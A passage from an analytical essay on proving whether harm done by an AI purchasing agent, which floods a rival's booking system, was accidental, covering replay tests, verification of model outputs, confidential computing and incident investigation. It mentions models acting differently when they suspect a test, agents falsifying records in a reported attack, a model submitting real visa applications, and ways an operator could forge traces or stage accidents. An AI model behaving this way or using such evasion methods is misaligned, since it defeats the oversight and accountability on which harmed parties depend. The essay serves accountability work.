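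The verdict on that agent was undecided only because of where the thresholds were set. With an upper threshold of 0.5, the same behaviour would have counted as intentional. The mathematics does not determine which threshold is right. B would want a lower one if believing a saboteur would do it serious harm, and a higher one if wrongly accusing A would lose it a valuable partner. Both sides should agree on the thresholds and the range of scenarios before the analysis, since the program keeps adding scenarios until it reaches a verdict or its limit.

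A high quotient also doesn't show that the agent was aiming at the harm. A driver who cares only about speed may be nearly as likely to hit the pedestrian as one who wants to. In the booking dispute, a stuck retry loop would have about as high a quotient as a saboteur in the original situation, because either would almost certainly bring B down. Their quotients differ only in altered scenarios. If B's system answers quickly, the loop stops after one request and its quotient drops to nearly zero, while the saboteur's stays high.

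Replaying the decision doesn't reveal what the agent believed. A car that mistakes an icy road for a dry one may brake too late in every scenario, and so look as if it intended to crash. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that intending a result involves believing that one's actions will cause it, which is partly why they claim only incomplete evidence of intention. Their method also needs a correct model of everything relevant in the environment. That is feasible for one crossing, but nobody has such a model of the websites and services that a purchasing agent deals with.

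### Re-running a language model's decision

An examiner can run a language model many times, but can't reduce it to a formula or a table of states. The log should hold the instructions, messages and tool results that the model had at the moment of decision. The examiner gives the model this context, records its next action, and repeats this until it is clear how often the model sends another request. The examiner then changes one fact in the context and repeats the runs. Bürger and colleagues used the same design when they added or removed one fact about a patient.

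Different changes bear on different parts of the accident claim:

| Changed fact | If the agent now sends far fewer requests | If it sends as many as before |
|---|---|---|
| B is no longer a rival | The rivalry contributed to the flood | No sign that the agent was targeting a rival |
| The reservation is already confirmed | The agent wanted the reservation | It had another reason, or missed the confirmation |
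| A message says plainly that A's requests are causing the overload | It had probably not understood the harm | It probably understood and didn't care |
| The words "at any cost" are missing from the instructions | A's wording contributed | The wording made little difference |

Suppose the agent floods B in 40 of 100 runs when the context describes B as a rival, and in 10 of 100 when it doesn't. A gap that large would almost never arise by chance, but a gap of 12 to 10 easily could. Smaller effects take more runs to detect: to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15% at the usual level of statistical significance, an examiner needs about 680 runs of each version. With a context of 20,000 tokens per run, that comes to about 27 million tokens, or roughly €80 at an assumed price of €3 per million, which is affordable even in a dispute over an hour's outage.

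If an examiner starts each replay from the moment B's first "server overloaded" message arrived, every run reaches the decision in dispute. If the examiner instead starts from the beginning, and one purchase in 10,000 ends in a flood, it would take about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one flood.

An edit can produce a misleading result, as when the sentence Ward and colleagues added drew GPT-4's attention to the danger of C-4. The examiner has to change the fact everywhere it appears in the context or restart from before it first appeared. Deleting "rival" from the instructions isn't enough if the agent's earlier reasoning, which is also in the context, mentions the competition between the two firms. It also helps to test an irrelevant change as a control, such as renaming B's street. If that changes the agent's behaviour as much as removing the rivalry does, the agent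 is reacting to small changes in wording, and the result doesn't show that the rivalry mattered.

The changes also complement each other. Suppose B divides its 30% for deliberate harm into 10% for aim and 20% for knowing indifference, and that removing the rivalry makes no difference in 95% of accidents, 95% of cases of indifference and 10% of cases of aim. If B sees no difference, its estimate for aim falls from 10% to about 1%, but its estimate for accident rises only from 70% to 77%, because the result is just as likely under indifference. Suppose also that the plain warning stops the agent in 90% of accidents and in 20% of deliberate cases of either kind. If the warning then stops the agent, B's estimate for accident rises to about 94%. These rates are illustrative, and B would have to measure the real ones on agents whose aims it knows.

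Like Bürger and colleagues' results, such a replay shows how the model tends to behave, not what happened in the run that caused the harm. To study that run, an examiner has to reproduce it exactly, which is difficult.

### Why identical inputs give different outputs

Language models usually choose each token partly at random. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so reusing the seed should give the same text, but in practice it often doesn't. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that identical results are not guaranteed even with the randomness turned off, a fixed seed, and one request at a time.

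The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000. But 4 + 4 is 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A model adds up many numbers for each token, and the order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other customers' requests the server is processing. If two possible tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the text then continues differently. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one model on the same input, with the randomness off, produced 80 different outputs.

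A mismatch therefore doesn't prove that A lied. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that in audits generally, even a correct computation may fail to match when an auditor repeats it. But a dishonest operator can also blame any mismatch on rounding.

Engineers can remove much of this variation. Special software makes the results independent of the other requests on the server, as long as the model, program and chip stay the same. *LLM-42* (2026) lets the server generate text at normal speed, checks the tokens before releasing them, and regenerates any that fail. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), the operator reports its hardware, software and the number of requests it processed together. The checker can then predict the exact output on several generations of Nvidia chips, so the check is pass or fail. A's log or its vendor's log should therefore record these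 details.

### Checking that the claimed model produced the text

When exact replay isn't possible, statistical checks can show whether a logged output came from the model that A names. In *TOPLOC* (2025), the provider saves a compact fingerprint of the model's activations as it generates text. A checker runs the same text through its own copy of the model and compares the fingerprints, allowing for rounding. In its tests, TOPLOC detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms. But Karvonen and colleagues report that its single threshold for all models misses small deviations, such as storing the model's numbers with fewer digits.

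The fingerprints take up little storage, at 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. If A's agent wrote 200 tokens before each of its 10,000 requests, they would fill about 16 megabytes. Checking is also faster than generating, because the checker already has the text and can process it all at once. In *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trained a model on strangers' computers, checks with TOPLOC took as little as a hundredth as long as the original work. The project could also check only a random sample of outputs, since a provider that doesn't know which ones will be checked has to be honest about all of them.

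Fingerprints of this kind have a serious weakness as evidence for an accident claim. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the fingerprints prove only that the model could process the text, not that it wrote it. A could write an innocent reasoning trace by hand, run it through the genuine model and obtain perfect fingerprints. These methods mainly target vendors who secretly serve a cheaper model, and who would save no money if they also had to run the genuine one, whereas a saboteur trying to escape blame would be willing to do the extra run.

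Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of each token. The model gives every possible next token a score. The program adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. A checker with the same seed can add the same random numbers, so any remaining difference comes from rounding or from a deviation. Suppose the log has "retry" where the checker's own run would pick "wait". Rounding can explain the difference if the checker's totals are 9.0 for "retry" and 9.1 for "wait", but not if they are 9 and 14.

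In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Token-DiFR almost perfectly detected a model stored at much lower precision within 300 tokens, while subtler changes took about 1,000 to 5,000. It was less sensitive when the provider and checker used different hardware. For one of the three models tested, it couldn't reliably detect a slight increase in randomness on different hardware, though a few thousand tokens were enough when the hardware matched. The method adds no overhead for the provider and works with standard software as long as the provider and checker both have the seed.

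These tests covered faults that affected a whole run, not a single forged sentence. A forged sentence should produce several large gaps in a row, so the method would probably catch it if the checker looked for such gaps as well as checking the average. But A must not control the seed. If A can choose it after the flood, A can generate 1,000 genuine traces with 1,000 seeds and hand over the one that makes it look most innocent. A could prevent this suspicion by depositing its seeds with an outsider in advance, or by letting B supply part of each one.

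The checks can also help an honest operator, because a fault in the vendor's service can cause an accident. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that kept the model from choosing its most likely tokens. It went unnoticed for weeks and led to errors such as Thai characters in answers to English questions. They also cite measurements showing that some vendors' versions of the model Kimi K2 were only 61% to 72% similar to a reference version in how they used tools. If A's agent ran on a faulty service, it might not flood B when replayed on a correct copy, and the mismatch with the log would support A's claim that the harm was an accident.

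All of this requires access to the model. If its weights are public, any examiner can run the checks. Otherwise the vendor has to run them or give an examiner access. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes how to identify the model behind a service from the outside, by asking it an everyday question many times and looking at the distribution of one-token answers. This can confirm that a replay is using the right model today, but it can't show which model answered A's agent on the day of the flood. *IMMACULATE* (2026) audits a selection of requests with cryptographic proofs, which also tolerate rounding.

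### Changed tools and suspected tests

By the time anyone replays the flood, B may have doubled its capacity and rewritten its error messages. These changes don't affect the replay of a single decision, since the logged context already contains everything the model saw. They do affect longer replays, because the examiner can play back B's recorded answers only while the agent makes the same requests as before. If the replayed agent opens B's status page, which the original never did, the log contains no response to play back.

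The examiner can then invent a plausible page or stop. Stopping is safer, and Judson and colleagues build the same restriction into soid. They keep the environment fixed from the chosen moment on and ask only what the program would decide, not how the world would respond. For B, it is often enough to know that the agent would have checked the status page instead of sending another request.

The model may also be unavailable. Vendors retire old versions, and outside investigators could not run the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A's contract with its vendor should guarantee access to the exact version for as long as A must keep its logs.

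A more difficult problem is that a model may behave differently if it suspects a test. An unchanged replay of one decision gives the model exactly the same text as before, with nothing to mark it as a replay. If the model suspected a test during the flood, it will suspect one again at about the same rate. Edited facts that don't fit the rest of the context and simulated tools that look artificial could make it more suspicious.

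A model that suspects a test may behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt, as Mythos 5 did when it published its package on PyPI. The examiner can count how often the model mentions a test in its reasoning traces in the edited and unedited runs, and distrust the comparison if the rates differ. Equal rates are only weak evidence that the comparison is sound, because a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

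Ordinary code can detect a test too. Judson and colleagues mention the "defeat devices" in some cars, software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution during it. A could add a similar check to the code around its model. Reading that code, or analysing it with soid, would be a better way to find the check than running the code again.

### Different beliefs behind the same behaviour

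Even with perfect replays, an observer cannot answer every question from behaviour alone. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study how far an observer can infer an agent's beliefs from its actions. They assume that the agent has an internal model of the world and chooses whatever that model predicts to be best.

They give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. It knows exactly how well each works for its present patients: 40% do well on treatment 0 and 60% on treatment 1. Now it has to treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Two internal models agree with everything observed so far but disagree about these new patients:

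| Internal model | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% do well | 80% do well | Treatment 1 |
| Second | 80% do well | 40% do well | Treatment 0 |

Nobody could tell from the AI's past behaviour which treatment it would choose, however long they had watched it.

Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision by an agent in a new situation. Ruling out a decision is easier if the new condition was already common in the observed data, and if the observer has seen the agent in several environments. If the agent knows that something has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision.

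Replay avoids part of this problem. B doesn't have to predict what A's agent would do if B were not a rival, because an examiner can put the agent in that situation and see. Each altered replay also adds another environment, which narrows down the internal models that fit. But nobody can replay every situation, so B should be cautious about conclusions that go far beyond the situations an examiner tried. For example, ten replays with slow answers give little information about how the agent would behave in a price war.

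To judge whether the agent was knowingly indifferent, B needs to know what harm it expected. Bellot and colleagues write in their introduction that nobody can infer this from behaviour alone, but their theorem confines the expected harm to a range. The theorem assumes that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its own decisions. A denies this, saying that its agent mistook late answers for refusals. Bellot and colleagues also relax the assumption, but the ranges widen as the agent's errors grow, so the theorem is least useful when an agent acted on a seriously false belief.

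B can learn more about what the agent believed by changing what the agent is told and seeing whether it stops, as with the plain warning about the overload. An examiner needs A's instructions, the full context and access to the model to do this, and the context may contain prices and customer data that A doesn't want a rival to see.

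## Proving the claim without exposing the operator's data

The context of a single decision may contain much of what A hides from its competitors, and A isn't free to share some of it. Privacy law limits what A may do with its customers' names and travel dates. Its contracts may forbid it to show one supplier's traffic to another. If A and B compete, exchanging price limits could break competition law.

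B can judge the accident claim without most of this material:

| What A holds | What B needs to learn from it | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' personal data | How many separate reservations lay behind the 10,000 requests | Names, dates, payment details |
| The model's weights | Whether the declared model made the decision | The weights |
| Instructions | Whether they mention B or tell the agent to book at any cost | The rest of the text |
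| Security settings | The waiting limit and any cap on retries | Passwords, network layout, unrepaired faults |
| Negotiating positions | Whether B's outage would have helped A | The highest price A would pay |
| Other clients' traffic | Whether slow answers from other suppliers set off the same loop | Who those suppliers are |

The last row could matter a great deal, because it is much less likely that A attacked B deliberately if the loop also flooded four suppliers that A had no reason to harm. But those four companies may not want B to know they were down.

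Four methods can give B the facts in the middle column while protecting the rest. They are ordered below by how much B must trust other people.

### Opening chosen log entries

If A gave the root hash of its log to an outsider before the dispute, it can show B one entry and a Merkle proof that the entry belongs to that log. This method, called selective disclosure, reveals nothing to B about the other entries. In a log of 20,000 entries, each proof takes 15 hashes, or 480 bytes.

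A can also open part of an entry if its logging program fingerprinted each field separately. B might then see the time, the recipient and the waiting limit, but not the customer's name. As with a short policy, every field needs its own long random string so that B can't guess the contents.

Genuine entries can still mislead. Suppose A discloses 200 pairs of log entries, each a timeout followed by a retry, while withholding a message that its staff sent to the agent somewhere between them: "They're down. Keep going." The 200 proofs are valid whether or not that message exists.

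B could pick the entries at random instead, but a random sample easily misses rare ones. If 50 of the 20,000 entries are incriminating, a sample of 100 misses all of them 78% of the time. B would have to open about 1,160 entries for a 95% chance of finding at least one, and 19,000 if only one entry is incriminating.

It is better for A to reveal the number, time and type of every entry and hide only the contents. B would then notice a missing number and see that a staff member sent the agent a message at 14:07. B could ask for that message, or ask someone neutral to read it. Both sides also have to agree on the period the log covers, because a log of the flood alone would leave out the change to the waiting limit on the Tuesday before.

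The same technique works on the numbers inside a model. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the operator fingerprints every intermediate value of a computation and then reveals the values along a path through the network. Fingerprinting the whole computation took 5.8 milliseconds, and checking the proof took about 12. The proof was about 3.4 megabytes, but it contains the model weights along the revealed path, which a vendor may not want to release.

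### Proving what a hidden model did

A zero-knowledge proof of inference (the running of a trained model) can show that the decision to retry came from the declared model, without revealing the model. A discloses a fingerprint of the weights from before the flood, the prompt or its fingerprint, and the output, but keeps the weights, any hidden text and all the model's intermediate calculations private. A then has to prove that there are private data that match the fingerprints and produce this output.

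The prover (the vendor's computer, if A rents its model) first runs the model and fingerprints all the intermediate values. It then turns the steps of the calculation into equations between polynomials, which a checker can test at random points without repeating the calculation. For example, two different polynomials of degree 3 agree at no more than three points. If the checker picks one of a trillion points at random, a false equation has at most a three in a trillion chance of passing.

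The prover computes these points from a fingerprint of everything it has fixed so far, so it can't pick convenient ones, and B doesn't have to be online to ask the questions. Random numbers mask the answers so that they reveal nothing private. B's computer can check the finished proof using only the public part.

Proving takes far more computing than running the model, but the gap has narrowed. zkLLM (2024) took 803 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters (weights). *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) covered every token of a reply, but only for small models. Two systems from November 2026 handle much larger ones. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved all 64 layers of a 32-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor. He also describes FlashProve, Anthropic's system, which works on a model with 400.7 billion parameters, about 16 billion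 of which are active for each token. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to hide the instructions and the reasoning as well as the weights.

| System | Model | Length | Proving time | Does the proof hide the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | One inference | 803 seconds | Yes |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 and Gemma 3 | Whole replies | 174 and 86 tokens a minute | Yes |
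| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds each, in batches of 24 | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 16,384 tokens | 398 seconds | No |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | One reply | 450 seconds | By design, but the security proof is incomplete |

These speeds depend on the hardware and the length of the text. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) ran DeepProve on 32 processor threads and took 104 seconds for 16 tokens of the smallest GPT-2, or about nine tokens a minute. According to the overview of the *AViD Workshop 2026*, the researcher Bing-Jyue Chen described real-time proofs for the most advanced models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

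These proofs are already affordable for a small dispute. Solberg's 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents at public prices. If B picked 100 of the agent's decisions at random, proving them would take about two and a half hours and cost $6.40. Proving all 10,000 would take almost 11 days and cost $640.

The technical limits are more serious for A than the price. Most of these systems prove the output of a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, because ordinary rounding varies from run to run. A must have been running that version on the day of the flood, because running it afterwards would probably not reproduce the ordinary model's message. In Solberg's tests on encyclopedia text, the whole-number version's top choice for the next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. At that rate, if each position were independent, the two would write an identical 20-token message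 only about 5% of the time.

Each of Solberg's proofs also reveals something about the computation. He estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so he recommends them for auditors and for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but he points out that it checks only one token by default and accepts a shortened reply as complete. A saboteur could drop the last sentence of a reasoning trace undetected, unless the log already held a fingerprint of the full text. Solberg is describing a competitor to his own system, though he also credits it with smaller proofs and better privacy.

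Song's system checks random samples of the ordinary computation and allows for rounding, so the operator doesn't have to change how it runs the model. At the default settings, a provider can replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. That is strict enough to catch a vendor secretly serving a cheaper model, the fraud Song mainly has in mind. But an accident claim may depend on one sentence of a trace, and a saboteur could forge that sentence while staying well under the limit. Lowering the limit to 10% of tokens would require about 6.6 times as much work to produce the proof and would still allow the forgery.

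A proof can avoid most of these problems when it concerns ordinary code or the log itself. It could show that a timeout preceded every retry, or that the same waiting limit applied to all suppliers, without revealing any log entries. Such checks involve far less arithmetic than running a language model, so proving them should take much less computation.

### Running an agreed test on sealed hardware

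A computer can also examine A's data without letting anyone look at them, by using a trusted execution environment, a part of the computer that its own operator can't read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes its three protections. The hardware encrypts the memory with keys that the host system never has, blocks tampering with that memory, and signs an attestation of the software it loaded, which a remote party can trace to the chip's manufacturer. Recent graphics processors extend these protections to language models.

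A and B could use such a machine like this:

1. They agree on a test program, read its code and note its fingerprint.
2. The machine loads the program and signs an attestation, and both sides check that it names the right fingerprint.
3. A sends in its log, instructions and reasoning traces in encrypted form, and B sends in its server records.
4. The program checks A's log against the root from before the flood, compares it with B's records, and replays the agent's decision with altered inputs.
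5. It releases the agreed verdict and erases everything else.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes this kind of arrangement for safety tests of AI models. It uses trusted hardware so that an auditor can check a model without exposing the model or the test data. The paper acknowledges that everyone still depends on the hardware's provider.

This method requires much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. Song cites measurements on one type of Nvidia chip in which sealed operation reduced throughput by 2.9% when the chip handled 64 requests at once, and by 15.4% when it handled one. The method also works with the ordinary version of the model. B could therefore run hundreds of replays on A's real prompts.

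Agreeing on the program is harder if both parties have secrets in their code. An ordinary sealed machine protects one customer from a cloud company. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that a test between two parties needs the same protections between two users of one machine. The parties can manage this with open code that both have read, but they can no longer agree on the program once each must add code that it won't show the other. One may want to hide the code around its model, while the other may want to hide how it detects faked traffic, since a saboteur who knew the method could prepare for it.

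Even a short verdict can reveal some of A's private data. Twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one value among more than a million, so B could find A's highest price with twenty well-chosen questions. A and B should agree on the questions in advance and limit how often B may repeat the test.

Physical access is a more serious weakness in this kind of dispute. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025 in which someone with access to a machine could extract secrets from its protected memory. Attackers who obtain the signing keys can produce false attestations. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that recovered a root secret from one generation of AMD server processors. *PAL*M* (2026), which attests to properties of large models, assumes that the Nvidia hardware is trustworthy and excludes physical attacks.

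That assumption fits a customer who fears hackers better than it fits B, who suspects the machine's owner. If the test runs on A's premises, A has all the time and access it needs for a physical attack. *TEE Anchor* notes that tightly guarded data centres resist such attacks better. The test should therefore run in a data centre that neither side owns, and B must trust the people who guard it as well as the chip's manufacturer.

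### What a correct computation leaves open

Suppose A proves that the declared model received a hidden prompt and output "retry". The prompt might have been "reserve a room for Tuesday" or "keep B's system busy until noon". In both cases the model would have run correctly, and the proof would look the same to B.

A fingerprint of hidden weights doesn't show that the harm was an accident, since a saboteur can train a model to harm B and fingerprint that model. Song cites an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a prover uses hidden weights that make most of a supposedly large model do no real work. The proof is still valid because the outputs come from the weights the prover committed to. Song also says his system doesn't prove that outside tools' answers are true. If A's own software fed the agent false timeouts, even a perfect proof would show only that the agent responded to them.

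Such a proof still has some value, because it rules out offenders who would have had to forge the model's output. If a third of deliberate offenders fall into that group and every honest operator can supply the proof, B's estimate of the probability that the harm was an accident rises from 70% to 0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.20), or 78%. The other two thirds instructed a real model to do harm, so they can supply the proof as easily as an honest operator can.

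Cryptography can come closer to establishing purpose by proving the results of altered replays. Detecting a rise in flooding from 10% to 15% would take 1,360 runs. At Solberg's speed for 4,096 tokens, proving those runs would take about 35 hours and cost $87. B would then know that removing the rivalry made no difference, without having to trust whoever ran the replays.

But a person still has to decide which facts to change and what the result implies about the agent's purpose. Replaying the agent also cannot show why an employee set a one-second limit.

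### Letting a neutral investigator see everything

An investigator can question that employee, read her emails and follow up on unexpected answers. The investigator sees all the private material and passes on only the findings, so A doesn't have to prove each statement separately. The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack worked roughly this way, though OpenAI set the inquiry's terms.

Aviation has long-standing rules for this kind of access. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, sets them in an annex to its founding treaty. The current edition, *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024), took effect in November 2024 and protects cockpit voice recordings, among other records. An earlier edition also lists witness statements, private medical information and investigators' opinions from their analysis. It allows protected records into the final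 report only where they are pertinent.

Protection of a cockpit recording starts when the accident happens and continues after the final report comes out, according to ICAO training slides. A designated authority can still release a record for another purpose if the benefit outweighs the likely damage to this and future investigations. According to SKYbrary, an aviation safety library, the protection exists because people may stop giving information to investigators if they fear that others will use it against them. SKYbrary also put worldwide implementation of laws that keep cockpit recordings from the public at about 49% in October 2020.

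A and B could copy much of this. A would give the investigator its full log, B would get a report without prices or customers' names, and neither could use the raw material for anything else. But an aviation inquiry aims to prevent the next accident and leaves blame to others, whereas B wants a finding about intent. A has less reason to be candid if that finding can lead directly to a ban or a claim for damages. The contract could give A more reason to be candid by guaranteeing that a proven accident won't end the relationship.

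The case of Korean Air Lines Flight 007 shows what recordings can settle. On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down the airliner after it strayed into Soviet airspace on its way to Seoul, killing all 269 people on board. The Soviet Union said the flight was a spying mission, while the other side said the crew had made a navigation error. Soviet searchers found the flight recorders, but their government kept the discovery secret, and Russia handed over the tapes only in the early 1990s.

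ICAO's first inquiry, in 1983, could offer only hypotheses about how the aircraft had left its route. When investigators later obtained the tapes, they found that the aircraft had held a constant compass heading for hours. Nothing in the last half hour of cockpit conversation suggested that the crew knew they were off course. This evidence strongly supported the explanation that the crew were mistaken about their position.

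Here the accuser withheld evidence that favoured the accused. If B's server records show slow answers just before the flood, B may be tempted to withhold those records too. A disclosure agreement should therefore also bind the harmed party.

The delay of nearly ten years left families without an answer and allowed conspiracy theories to develop that persisted despite the evidence against them. A dispute between A and B would need to be settled much sooner, because B has to decide about the ban within days, and after a year A may have deleted the log and A's vendor may have retired the model.

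Full access to the records doesn't always settle intent. EgyptAir Flight 990 crashed into the Atlantic in 1999 with 217 people on board, and investigators recovered both flight recorders. American investigators and the Egyptian authorities had the same recordings but disagreed about the cause. The Americans attributed the crash to the relief first officer's control inputs but did not determine why he made them, while the Egyptians blamed a mechanical fault.

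### Who would investigate?

No public body yet does this routinely for AI agents. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* observes that recent investigations were voluntary and limited, and that current reporting rules don't ensure independent ones. Californian officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation.

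In September 2026, Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reported that experts wanted a new US federal agency to investigate such incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an incident that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model in testing was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load, and the model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the real State Department website. Anthropic had itself reported the episode to the government. The White House's new AI task force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put an official in charge of designing a reporting process.

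Senator Edward Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act would go further than reporting by creating a five-member board. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*, the board could compel companies to hand over evidence and would publish its findings, but would have no regulatory powers. It would also collect anonymous reports of near misses. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* says the bill responds to companies largely investigating their own agents' break-ins, which critics consider a conflict of interest. DiMolfetta's *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (18 November 2026) reported on a bipartisan proposal for a review board.

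The power to compel evidence would fill the main gap in the Hugging Face inquiry, where the outsiders saw only what OpenAI chose to show them. But Markey's board would investigate major incidents, particularly those affecting federal systems or critical infrastructure, so it wouldn't look into an hour-long outage at a booking firm.

StateScoop reports on a framework under which companies in Utah's AI testing programme would pledge to publish the findings of their investigations. A similar pledge may suit smaller cases. A and B could write it into their contract and name an investigator there, before either has a reason to prefer a particular candidate.

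### Cost, delay, leakage and trust

The delays in this table are rough estimates for the booking dispute, and they assume that A kept the necessary records:

| Method | Cost | Delay | What leaks | Whom B must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective disclosure | Very little beyond keeping the log | Minutes to hours | The opened entries | A, to have logged the truth and left nothing important closed |
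| Zero-knowledge proof | Roughly 40 to 100 times the original computation | Minutes to days | The statement proved, if the system fully hides the rest | The designers of the proof system, and A for the inputs |
| Sealed hardware | Computing up to about 15% slower, plus work on the test program | Days to agree on the test, then hours | The verdict | The chip's manufacturer and whoever guards the machine, and A for the inputs |
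| Neutral investigator | Professional fees, and computing for large logs | Weeks or months | The findings, and anything the investigator lets slip | The investigator |

After an hour's outage, B would probably start with opened entries and ask for more only if they left a serious doubt. If the entry types show a staff message at 14:07, an investigator could read that one message and report whether it concerned B, which would take an afternoon instead of weeks. The investigator can also check the message against the root that A lodged before the dispute, so B doesn't have to trust A to have handed over the original, though B still has to trust the investigator's reading of it.

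## Staged accidents, selective disclosure and the meaning of silence

If A and B agree in advance on what counts as proof, A knows before any harm occurs what an innocent operator's records should look like. Most operators will respond by storing the agent's prompts, depositing fingerprints on time and capping the retries, because they may later have to show that they did. But an operator that wants B's system to fail can use the same knowledge to choose a kind of harm that will pass the check.

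### Real faults put to use

Such an operator doesn't have to falsify records the way the agents in the Hugging Face case did, because it can let a real fault do the damage. Suppose A's staff learn in March that the retry loop floods any system that answers slowly. B is the only supplier whose system gets that slow, and only on busy weekends. The repair would take a day, but nobody makes it. When the flood comes in June, the log shows a timeout before every retry, and any reasoning trace contains an honest mistake. A replay without the rivalry produces the same flood, because the agent isn't targeting anyone.

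The agent's records are complete and true here, but the claim that the harm was an accident is false, because that claim also covers what the operator knowingly accepted. Any evidence of that would be in A's fault reports and repair history, so B should ask when A learned of the fault as well as what the agent did. However, a decision to leave a fault alone may produce no document.

An operator can plan around a published tolerance in a similar way. If B excuses three proven accidents a year, an operator that gains €20,000 from each can take €60,000 a year without losing B's business. A regular pattern of accidents can expose the scheme. If A has genuine faults independently and about once a year on average, it will have exactly three in about 6% of years. Only about one honest operator in 4,300 would have exactly three in each of three successive years.

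B could keep its limit secret, but then an honest A might mistake the penalty for an attack. It seems better to replace the sharp limit with penalties that increase with each further accident, such as higher compensation or a lower cap on A's traffic.

### Not looking and not saying

An operator can also avoid acquiring the knowledge that would count against it. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, studied this with a game in which one player chose between two ways of dividing money with another. In some versions, the chooser didn't know how much each option would give the other player but could find out for free by clicking a button. Many didn't click, and they made fewer fair choices. Larson and Capra (2009) repeated the experiment under double-blind conditions and confirmed the result.

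A's staff would be in the same position if they never measured the load that their agent puts on other companies. Their emails would not show that they foresaw the harm, because nobody had checked. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* adds that people can maintain a biased belief much more easily when all their peers share it, which could apply to a whole engineering team. A contract can deal with this ignorance by requiring A to check, for instance by making the agent read overload messages and report them to a person. A's ignorance would then be a breach in itself, and B would not have to prove that it was deliberate.

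Vague goals can have a similar effect, since an operator may get the harmful conduct it wants without ever asking for it. The best experimental evidence on this comes from Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants saw the results of ten die rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6. In the first study, the experimenters assigned 597 people at random either to report the rolls themselves or to delegate the reports to a machine in one of three ways:

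| How the participant handled the reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls in person | 95% |
| Wrote a rule saying what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The dial let people cheat without saying how. A second study with 801 participants gave nearly the same rates among those who delegated. In a supplementary study, participants who chose an agent by its past reports preferred dishonest agents. An operator could likewise choose an agent with a history of faults that benefit its operator, and give it proper instructions.

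Written instructions, which most operators of language-model agents use, produced less cheating than the dial. Participants described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some dishonesty, similar to the rate with explicit rules. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of requests for full cheating on the die rolls, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. Human agents complied with only about 25% to 40% of such requests across this task and a similar one about tax, even though complying earned them more. Newer models may behave differently.

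The results of Köbis and colleagues suggest that vagueness makes dishonesty easier, perhaps without much planning. They are weak evidence that operators choose vague instructions to prepare a defence, because nobody investigated or punished these participants and the sums were tiny. The researchers had also predicted that more people would delegate when the interface was vague, but about half delegated whichever interface they had. Köbis and colleagues also note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people.

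Of the six warnings tested, an explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's instructions, reduced cheating most. A and B's contract could similarly require A's instructions to include "stop sending requests after an overload message". B could then check whether that sentence was there, instead of guessing what "book at any cost" was meant to achieve.

### What a run of accidents shows

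A single staged accident may be impossible to tell from a real one, but staged accidents tend to benefit the operator and real ones often don't. Suppose 30% of an honest operator's accidents happen to benefit it, compared with 90% for an operator that stages them all. B starts at 70% for an honest operator, and then sees nothing but accidents that helped A:

| Favourable accidents in a row | Chance of this run if A is honest | B's estimate that A is honest |
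|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 70% |
| 1 | 30% | 44% |
| 2 | 9% | 21% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 8% |
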